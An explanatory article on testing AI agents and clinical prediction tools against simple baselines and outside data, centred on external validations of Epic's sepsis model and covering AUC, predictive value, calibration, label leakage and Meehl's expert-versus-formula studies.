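# Testing whether an AI agent beats a simple baseline, with lessons from failed clinical prediction tools

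## Baselines, outside tests and the measures used to score them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Companies build agents to write software, search the web and answer customers, and they tend to advertise them by the share of test tasks they got right. That score means little on its own. Ninety per cent is a poor result if a one-line rule gets ninety-five on the same cases, and it doesn't help a buyer whose cases are nothing like the ones tested. A useful test therefore needs a baseline, which is a simpler or existing method that handles the same cases and that the new system must beat to justify its use. It also needs cases from somewhere the system's makers did not choose. Hospitals learned this when an alert they had installed for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) failed in tests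 by other researchers.

### Agents and their scaffolds

Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI that plans, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, emphasize a feedback loop in which the system acts, observes what happened and picks its next action accordingly. That rules out a single question to a chatbot, as well as a script that runs through the same steps whatever comes back. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent when people supervise it less, for instance, or when the model rather than a fixed program decides what happens next.

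A fixed script that calls a language model once per case falls outside Guo and colleagues' definition, but it may be able to do the agent's whole job. If it can, the agent has to be tested against it as a baseline.

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold (some writers say harness), which is the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an external calculator that helps a model with mathematics. Anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the scaffold working together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

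*ReCreate* (2026) compared five open-source coding agents on 300 software issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. All five used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but had different scaffolds, meaning their prompts, workflows and tools. The best agent solved 147 issues. The model solved another 37 in at least one of the other scaffolds, for a total of 184. Only 52 issues were solved by all five agents.

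*ReCreate* attributes that whole gap to the scaffolds, which probably overstates their effect. Language models give different answers on different runs, so five attempts in one scaffold would also have solved more issues than one attempt. A second comparison also suggests that the scaffold matters, though the cause is similarly uncertain. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecast in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a related coding benchmark under "low elicitation" and 62.2% under "high elicitation", meaning less or more effort to draw out what the model can do. Both models are now old, so the numbers show that the effect can be large but not how large it is for current systems.

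### Two comparisons that people confuse

The claim that an agent "beats the baseline" can mean either that it does better than the organisation's current process or a method without AI, or that an elaborate agent does better than a minimal one, which is the same model in the plainest workable scaffold. A company deciding whether to automate a job needs the comparison with its current process. An engineer who wants to know whether six months of work on prompts and tools improved the agent needs the comparison with the minimal agent.

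Beating one baseline doesn't show that an agent will beat the other. An elaborate agent can outscore its minimal version and still lose to a simple rule. If both versions beat the rule by the same wide margin, the buyer has good reason to use AI but no reason to pay for the elaborate version.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that simple methods, such as calling the model several times, could outperform complex agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, while costing much less. This is strong evidence against those particular scaffolds, but it doesn't show whether any of these systems improved on a programmer working without a language model, because the comparison included no such programmer. Uplift studies do address the existing process. Bengio and colleagues define them as comparing how people perform a task with AI and how they perform it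 with a baseline such as internet access alone.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) observes that papers routinely report gains over the bare model but rarely work out how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked at nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models in their study with the same scaffold. When two agents differ in both model and scaffold, a difference in their performance could come from either.

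### Scoring a system on 1,000 patients

Medicine has well-developed terms for measuring how well a system sorts cases into yes and no, and they also apply to AI agents that do this. Suppose a hospital uses a system that estimates each general-ward patient's risk of deteriorating within a day and alerts a nurse when the risk is above a threshold. The system is invented, but the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is realistic. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts it at about 2% per patient per day.

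| | Deteriorates | Does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the system leaves unflagged, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The nurse sees only the alarms and wants to know how many of them are real. Positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 16 of 114, or 14%, so about six in seven alarms are false even though sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high.

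The cause is the base rate. Patients who stay stable outnumber those who deteriorate by 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among the 980 produces far more alarms than an 80% success rate among the 20. Written out, with the base rate as *b*:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - b)}$$

On a ward where 20% of patients deteriorate, the same system raises 160 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients. Its positive predictive value rises to 67%, although the system has not changed.

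More accurate tests reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculate that, at a base rate of 2%, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity is right in about two out of three alarms. If specificity falls to 96%, it is right in one out of three. They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test had almost perfect sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus, so her chance of being infected after the positive result was only around 4%.

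A positive predictive value therefore doesn't carry over to a group in which the problem is more or less common. *AETHER*, which describes a smartphone system for monitoring the blood supply of surgically transplanted tissue, reports a value of 0.71 for a group of patients in which 24% had the problem. It projects a value of about 0.29 if the rate were a more typical 5%. Whether a low value is tolerable depends on how much work each alarm creates and how serious a missed case would be. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think one true alarm in five can be acceptable if checking a patient takes a moment and missing a case may lead to a death.

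Plain accuracy, the share of all cases decided correctly, shows none of this. The invented system is right about 898 patients in 1,000, while a useless system that never raises an alarm is right about 980. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule that the more lopsided the outcomes, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by putting everyone in the same group.

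The table describes one threshold. With a lower threshold, the system catches more of the 20 patients who deteriorate but raises more false alarms. AUC ("area under the curve", also known as the C-statistic) measures how well the system ranks cases, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. With 20 patients who deteriorate and 980 who do not, there are 19,600 such pairs, and AUC is the share that the system puts in the right order, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

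Specialists disagree about how far to trust AUC when the outcome is rare. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think it misleads hospitals, and illustrate this with two made-up warning scores. The first has an AUC of 0.93. At a threshold that catches 85% of deteriorating patients, it prompts staff to visit 16 of every 100 patients each day, and about one in nine of those visits is warranted. The second has an AUC of 0.88 and catches 70%, but it prompts only six visits per 100 patients each day, of which about one in three is warranted. A ward short of staff might reasonably choose the second score despite its lower AUC. Van Calster and colleagues respond to such criticism that AUC was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors, and that it measures ranking well whether the outcome is rare or common. They also say that no value of AUC makes a model useful, so both groups agree that a hospital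 shouldn't choose a model on AUC alone.

AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should turn out to have the outcome. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would destroy calibration, since even patients in grave danger would be given a risk of 1% or less, but AUC would not change because the patients would stay in the same order.

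Real systems can lose calibration while keeping their AUC. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Over the same period, the average risk it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, a surgeon who turned away everyone above a fixed predicted risk would have been refusing many patients whose actual risk was far lower than predicted.

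Yes-or-no answers from an agent are enough to fill in a table like the one above and calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. To measure calibration or AUC over a range of thresholds, the agent must also give a score or a probability with each answer.

### Held-back cases and outside validation

All of these measures depend on which cases go into the table. A system nearly always looks good on the cases used to build it, so developers commonly hold some cases back and test it on those. This guards against a system that has merely memorised its examples, but it does not show how well the system will work elsewhere. That requires outside validation, a test on cases from a place, period or population that the developers did not use to build the system. Medical researchers call this external validation, and they call tests within the original population internal validation.

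People often mistake a test on held-back data for an outside test. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to papers that split one dataset at random and label the halves "independent". The halves share no patients, but they come from the same source. The same problem can arise with data from several hospitals. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools for predicting difficult gallbladder operations, classes a study as internal validation if its researchers pooled patients from many centres and then divided the pool at random.

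Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper discusses a hip fracture detection model with a weakness that a random split missed. The model was trained on X-rays from several sites and reached an AUC of 0.78 on held-back images. Researchers then compared fracture and non-fracture images from patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on hospital details such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from hospital practices that were also reflected in the held-back images, so testing on those images did not expose the problem.

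Prediction models often perform worse outside the data they were developed on. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the developers' data to 0.64 at external validation. Part of the drop occurred because the outside patients resembled one another more closely, which makes them harder to rank. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, which accounts for about a third of the drop. A good external result shows how a model performs at the place and time of that test, and Van Calster and colleagues refuse to call any model "validated" on the basis of one such result.

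Of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease in the review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 136 reported no clearly identifiable held-back or external test. Similarly, *AI Agents That Matter* found in 2024 that most of the agent benchmarks it examined lacked an appropriate held-back set.

### A refund agent

In an invented example, a vendor sells an agent that approves or refuses customers' refund requests. The vendor says the agent decides 92% of requests correctly for existing clients. At a retailer considering buying the agent, 85% of requests deserve approval, so approving every request would be correct 85% of the time.

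## The sepsis alert that failed when other researchers tested it

Like that retailer, hospitals that switched on Epic's sepsis alert got most of what they knew about its accuracy from the vendor and a few of its other clients. Epic Systems sells electronic health records, and in 2021 Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* put its share of US hospitals and health systems at 56%. The alert came with the records software, so it spread easily. Epic said 170 customers were using it, with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

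Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018, is a logistic regression, not an agent or a language model. It multiplies each item from the patient's record by a fixed weight and turns the sum into a risk score. Epic set the weights using records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, covering 405,000 encounters (hospital stays or visits) according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software recalculates each patient's score, which runs from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

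### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had licensed the model. Nobody independent had checked how well it worked until Singh, Andrew Wong and other colleagues did so in a study published in 2021. They took the scores that the software had already produced for 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared them with which patients went on to have sepsis.

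The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Michigan used a threshold of 6, and the published counts are enough to fill in the whole table at that threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert on 18% of all hospitalizations. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

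That is poor, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the alert also needs to know how often doctors would have learned anything new from it. The Michigan team checked which patients had received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Only 183 patients with sepsis had an alert and received antibiotics later than that or not at all. With 6,971 alerts in total, that is about one useful warning in 38, even if all 183 would have been treated sooner because of the alert. The existing process here was doctors working without an alert, and they gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed.

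### Epic's reply and the dispute over what sepsis is

Epic objected that Michigan had set the threshold low. A spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while a higher one, which produces fewer false alarms, would be better for ward doctors and nurses. The company also said the researchers had ignored the tuning needed before real use. It rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers' administrators could see the full formula.

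A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it can only increase the share of cases missed, which was already two in three, and it doesn't change the AUC of 0.63. If tuning version 1 means choosing a threshold, that doesn't improve the AUC either, because the weights in the formula were fixed. Even a hospital that can read the formula doesn't know from that alone how well the formula ranks its own patients.

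Singh had a better explanation for the gap, and says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Doctors still disagree about how to define sepsis, so anyone evaluating a sepsis model must first choose a label, which is the rule for deciding which patients had it and when it began. Epic counted patients whose hospital stay was billed as sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

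Singh still thought Epic's label was poor, for two reasons. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, so billing codes don't reliably show who had sepsis. The label also dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor acted, which made the target sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and an alert would be most useful in those cases.

Evidence from other hospitals supports the idea that the label accounts for part of the gap. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a test of Epic's model that used diagnosis codes as the label and reached an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. That test took place in a different hospital, so the label may not be the whole reason. Dutta and colleagues' own study is cleaner, although it concerns the model's second version.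 They ran it silently, with no alerts reaching staff, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. Then they scored the same predictions against three standard definitions:

- Sepsis-3, which researchers favour and on which the second version was trained, found sepsis in 2.9% of encounters and gave an AUC of 0.89.
- SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, found it in 1.2% and gave 0.94.
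- The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed for surveillance, found it in 2.0% and gave 0.85.

Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by 0.09, even though the patients and scores were identical. The gap in the Michigan dispute was between 0.13 and 0.20, so a difference in definitions could plausibly explain a good part of it even if neither side miscalculated. Buyers can't meaningfully compare AUCs from vendors that define sepsis differently.

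### Nine hospitals and a pandemic

One hospital's bad result might be chance, so Lyons and colleagues looked at more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022 for their research letter *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023). They found that version 1 of the model performed worse where sepsis was more common, where more patients had several illnesses at once, and where more had cancer. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests this is because sepsis is hard to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems. The researchers thought such models might be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, but the hospitals with the most sepsis have the most to gain from a good alert.

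*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined those nine hospitals with two other studies, for a total of 922,754 cases. The pooled AUC for version 1 was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 99.7%. This means the differences between hospitals are real but not necessarily large, because chance explains very little of the variation in samples this big. Since 0.65 is an average across differing hospitals, a hospital should not expect its own AUC to match it.

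*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in another setting. Later researchers list it among the studies that found version 1 ranked patients poorly.

Conditions at a site can also change while the model stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts the model would have triggered with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients triggering an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

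The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have correctly reflected that the remaining patients were sicker. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier people from the wards. Either way, nurses had more alarms to answer, and procedures meant for bacterial sepsis didn't necessarily fit patients with a new virus.

### Scores that rose after doctors had acted

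The 2021 Michigan test counted scores up to the onset of sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, noticed that this is often too late. Doctors who suspect sepsis order a blood culture, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics without waiting for the patient to meet the formal criteria. A score calculated after that point can't alert them, because they already suspect sepsis.

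The researchers studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the four orders came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers assigned each hospitalization the highest score that version 1 had produced before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier and recalculated the AUC at each step. They used the hospital's threshold of 6 for the other measures. At the two earlier cut-offs, they also tested a simple regression of their own, which used vital signs, nurses' assessments, age and other background facts, and past visits, but no doctors' orders.

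| Scores counted | AUC, version 1 | Sensitivity, version 1 | Positive predictive value, version 1 | AUC, plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

The 0.87 is less impressive than it looks because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance and flags one in five of those who will develop sepsis.

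A model can get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspects. In an invented example, a doctor sees at 2:00 that a patient is feverish and confused, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so its score jumps and an alert fires at 2:20. At 3:00 a laboratory result comes back and the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis. The model is counted as predicting sepsis 40 minutes early, even though the alert was triggered by the doctor's own response to it. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information that gives away the answer and that would be missing when someone needs the prediction. The timing is realistic, since among patients who received antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met.

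In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said that some of the data probably encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. Leakage is not the only possible reason the AUC fell, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. The median patient with sepsis had only 22 clinical orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when the criteria were met.

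The plain regression is a useful comparison because it contains no orders, and so has no such leak, but has the same shortage of early data. Its AUC fell by 0.09 when the cut-off moved from the criteria to the first order, while version 1's fell by 0.15. This suggests, roughly, that most of version 1's drop came from having to predict earlier, and the remaining 0.06 from losing the information in doctors' orders. The way the researchers assigned scores may also have lowered both models' AUCs. A patient whose sepsis begins after five hours, the median here, has few scores from which to take the highest, while a patient who never gets sepsis or any of the four orders continues to be scored until discharge. This might explain how an AUC could end up slightly below 0.5.

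Kamran and colleagues only hypothesize that antibiotics were responsible. When they applied the cut-offs one order at a time, the AUC fell the most with the blood culture, to 0.53, and the least with fluids, to 0.61. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect infection, so the pattern fits a model that follows their judgement, but it doesn't show which input was responsible.

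The regression, which a university team built as a yardstick, also did almost as well as version 1 of the commercial product. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, the regression scored 0.60 and version 1 scored 0.62. A hospital that had seen both scores before adopting the alert would have had little reason to be impressed by either.

According to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and reported fewer sepsis deaths and earlier antibiotics. These results are evidence about care rather than prediction, and trials of sepsis alerts should be grouped with tests in real use.

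### The second version

By the time of that reply, Epic had changed the model in ways that closely matched the criticism. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes documents in which Epic recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. The new version, released in 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the output of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before. Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, although more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

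The largest outside test appeared in February 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems from the day each system went live with version 2. All four had tuned the model on their own past patients. Version 1 kept running silently, so the researchers could score both versions on the same patients. They used the Sepsis-3 definition and discarded every score after onset. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

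| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 0.07 to 0.14. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and this time the outside results matched or exceeded the vendor's.

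The leak also seems mostly closed. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. In a similar check under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they stopped at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. The four-site study shows no comparable drop for lactate, so either practice differs at the Boston-area hospitals or the alert still depends partly on doctors' suspicions there.

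The most practical finding in the table is how much the thresholds differ between hospitals. A score of 14 at Michigan catches the same share of sepsis cases as a score of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and only a local test could have shown how many fewer. The base rate also affects how many alarms are real. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but only one in five of its alarms is real, compared with one in four at Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

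These results are strong partly because of who and what the tests included. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has had no complete blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Sixty per cent of the remaining patients got a warning before onset, so a fairer estimate for all sepsis patients there is 42%. No model could have given much notice in the excluded cases, but a hospital still has to plan staffing for them.

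Emergency visits matter more, because both studies counted people who came to the emergency department and went home, and most of them are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. They made up 68% of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' study. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 rather than 0.89. The 0.63 from 2021 came from hospitalized patients, so the difference between it and MetroHealth's 0.92 shouldn't be read as progress. The comparison with version 1 is more reliable because it uses the same encounters.

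Wong and colleagues also note that staff could see version 2's alerts during the study. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how Sepsis-3 determines whether a patient has sepsis, so the alert itself could help make the prediction correct. The effect is probably small, because the researchers found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, and version 1 had already been raising alerts before it. Tests in silent mode avoid this problem.

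### Counting patients or counting predictions

The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays five days has 480 of them. All of the AUCs above, except any from the plain regression, depend on how researchers reduced these scores to a single AUC. They usually take each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, compared this method with an alternative on the same patients and found very different results.

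The researchers used 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 of the alert was running silently without any local training. In the per-patient analysis, they took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or over the whole stay if the patient never had sepsis. The AUC was 0.86. In the per-prediction analysis, they started two hours after admission and, for each hour of the stay, compared the highest score of the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC, averaged over the hours, was 0.62. At a threshold of 25, there were about six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients and 24 when they counted predictions.

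Several things push the per-patient figure up. Suppose a patient triggers an alert on Monday, another on Tuesday, and develops sepsis on Thursday evening after a third alert that afternoon. The per-patient analysis looks only at the eight hours before onset, so it records a success and throws away the two false alarms. The researcher can do this only because they know when the sepsis began, which no nurse knew on Monday. Patients without sepsis also had less time in which to set off a false alarm. Half of them left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay for those with sepsis was 6.8 days. (In Kamran and colleagues' study, which covered inpatients only, the stays of patients without sepsis were much longer, so the same habit of taking the highest score could have worked against the model there.)

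Per-patient scoring measures whether the model ever flags the right people before they fall ill, which may be enough for putting someone on a watch list. A nurse responding to an alarm wants to know whether that alarm is likely to be right, and the per-prediction figure is closer to measuring that. Results from the 2021 Michigan study had already suggested a gap between the two measures. If staff had rechecked patients every time version 1's score went above 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

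Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They attributed the drop to early false alarms, which can suppress a later, correct alert for a patient who goes on to develop sepsis. An alert system's accuracy can therefore depend on a setting outside the model.

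The AUC of locally trained copies of version 2 fell much less when researchers scored each prediction instead of each encounter. At Mass General Brigham it went from 0.89 per encounter to 0.84 per prediction, again looking eight hours ahead. At the four sites in Wong and colleagues' study, the per-prediction AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86 looking four hours ahead. Local training may well be part of the reason, but the hospitals and the AUC calculations also differed. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so they only compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. The other two teams appear to have pooled all predictions. Pooling raises the AUC of a model that gives high scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, even if its scores don't distinguish the new arrivals who develop sepsis from those who don't. To find out whether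 local training explains the difference, someone would have to run the locally trained and untrained versions on the same patients and score them the same way.

The alert has low precision whichever version is used. At the four sites, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Muting cuts the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

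### Five faults, and the comparison still missing

The dispute over Epic's model was often about a single number, but at least five factors can make that number misleading. Researchers have measured the effect of four of them by changing one thing and keeping the model the same, or nearly the same. For the fifth, the relevant figure is a simpler method's score.

| Fault | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
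| Label | Version 2 at Mass General Brigham, by two definitions of sepsis | 0.94 or 0.85 |
| Timing | Version 1 at Michigan, with all scores or only those before doctors acted | 0.87 or 0.47 |
| Unit of counting | Version 2 near Boston, per patient or per prediction | 0.86 or 0.62 |
| Site | Version 2, locally tuned, at MetroHealth or Michigan | 0.92 or 0.82 |
| Missing comparison | Version 1 or a plain regression at Michigan, before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 or 0.60 |

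Epic could fix some of these problems by changing the model, and it largely did so for timing. Training the model on each hospital's own data helps with differences between hospitals but doesn't remove them. Whoever runs the test chooses the label and the unit of counting, so a better model won't fix problems with either.

The missing comparison with a simple rule has received the least attention. Long before machine learning, hospitals screened for sepsis with rules such as SIRS, which counts how many of four measurements are abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Any hospital considering Epic's model could use such a rule at almost no cost.

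When researchers compared version 1 with simple scores, it did better on some measures and worse on others. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), from a group of five hospitals, found it moderately accurate and better than the group's existing early warning score. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared it with three simple scores in 60,507 admissions. At a threshold of 8, it had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. But it turned positive later than SIRS and SOFA, a score of organ function, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that it also missed a higher share of true cases. Being later than a rule that a nurse can work out by hand is a serious drawback for a tool sold as an early warning, even if it gives fewer false alarms.

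*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) found that an algorithm with a higher AUC can produce a less effective alert system when staff have time to respond to only a limited number of alerts. The study used 85,160 encounters from eight New York hospitals that rely on SIRS alerts and were considering replacing them with Epic's score.

None of the three 2026 validations of version 2 ran SIRS or a similar rule on the same patients. Wong and colleagues say that version 2 outperforms such scores, but they base this on results from other studies. That is weak support because AUC can vary widely between sites: version 1's was 0.65 at one and 0.84 at another. A hospital that uses SIRS today can learn from these validations that version 2 is better than version 1, but not how many more cases version 2 would catch than SIRS, or how much earlier.

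## What studies of expert judgement against simple formulas found

For nearly a century, psychologists have been making the comparison that the sepsis studies left out. The earliest case that Grove and Meehl (1996) knew of, described in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, dates from 1928. For each of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois, a sociologist named Burgess counted how many of 21 facts (such as age and earlier offences) experts would consider favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

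The psychologist Paul Meehl generalised such contests in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, asking whether an expert or a formula should combine the facts about a person once they have been gathered. The clinical method combines them by judgement, whether the judge is a doctor, a loan officer or a parole board. The actuarial method, often called mechanical or statistical prediction, combines them by a fixed rule based on observed frequencies. Grove and Lloyd (2006), in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call the distinction between gathering data and combining them crucial. Meehl's question is only about combining them, so the formula can include a psychiatrist's impression from an interview as one of its numbers.

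Meehl found about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with a formula. By his count, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and a later critic showed that one to be a tie.

### The terms of a fair contest

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl set two conditions for a fair comparison in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). The expert and the formula must use the same data, and the formula must be tested on new cases, so that overfitting (matching chance features of the sample used to build the formula) doesn't inflate its measured accuracy.

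Researchers often break the condition that the expert and the formula get the same data, but nearly always in the expert's favour. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the experts had all the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts. A 1943 study of first-year college grades is typical. The equation used an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors had these plus other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

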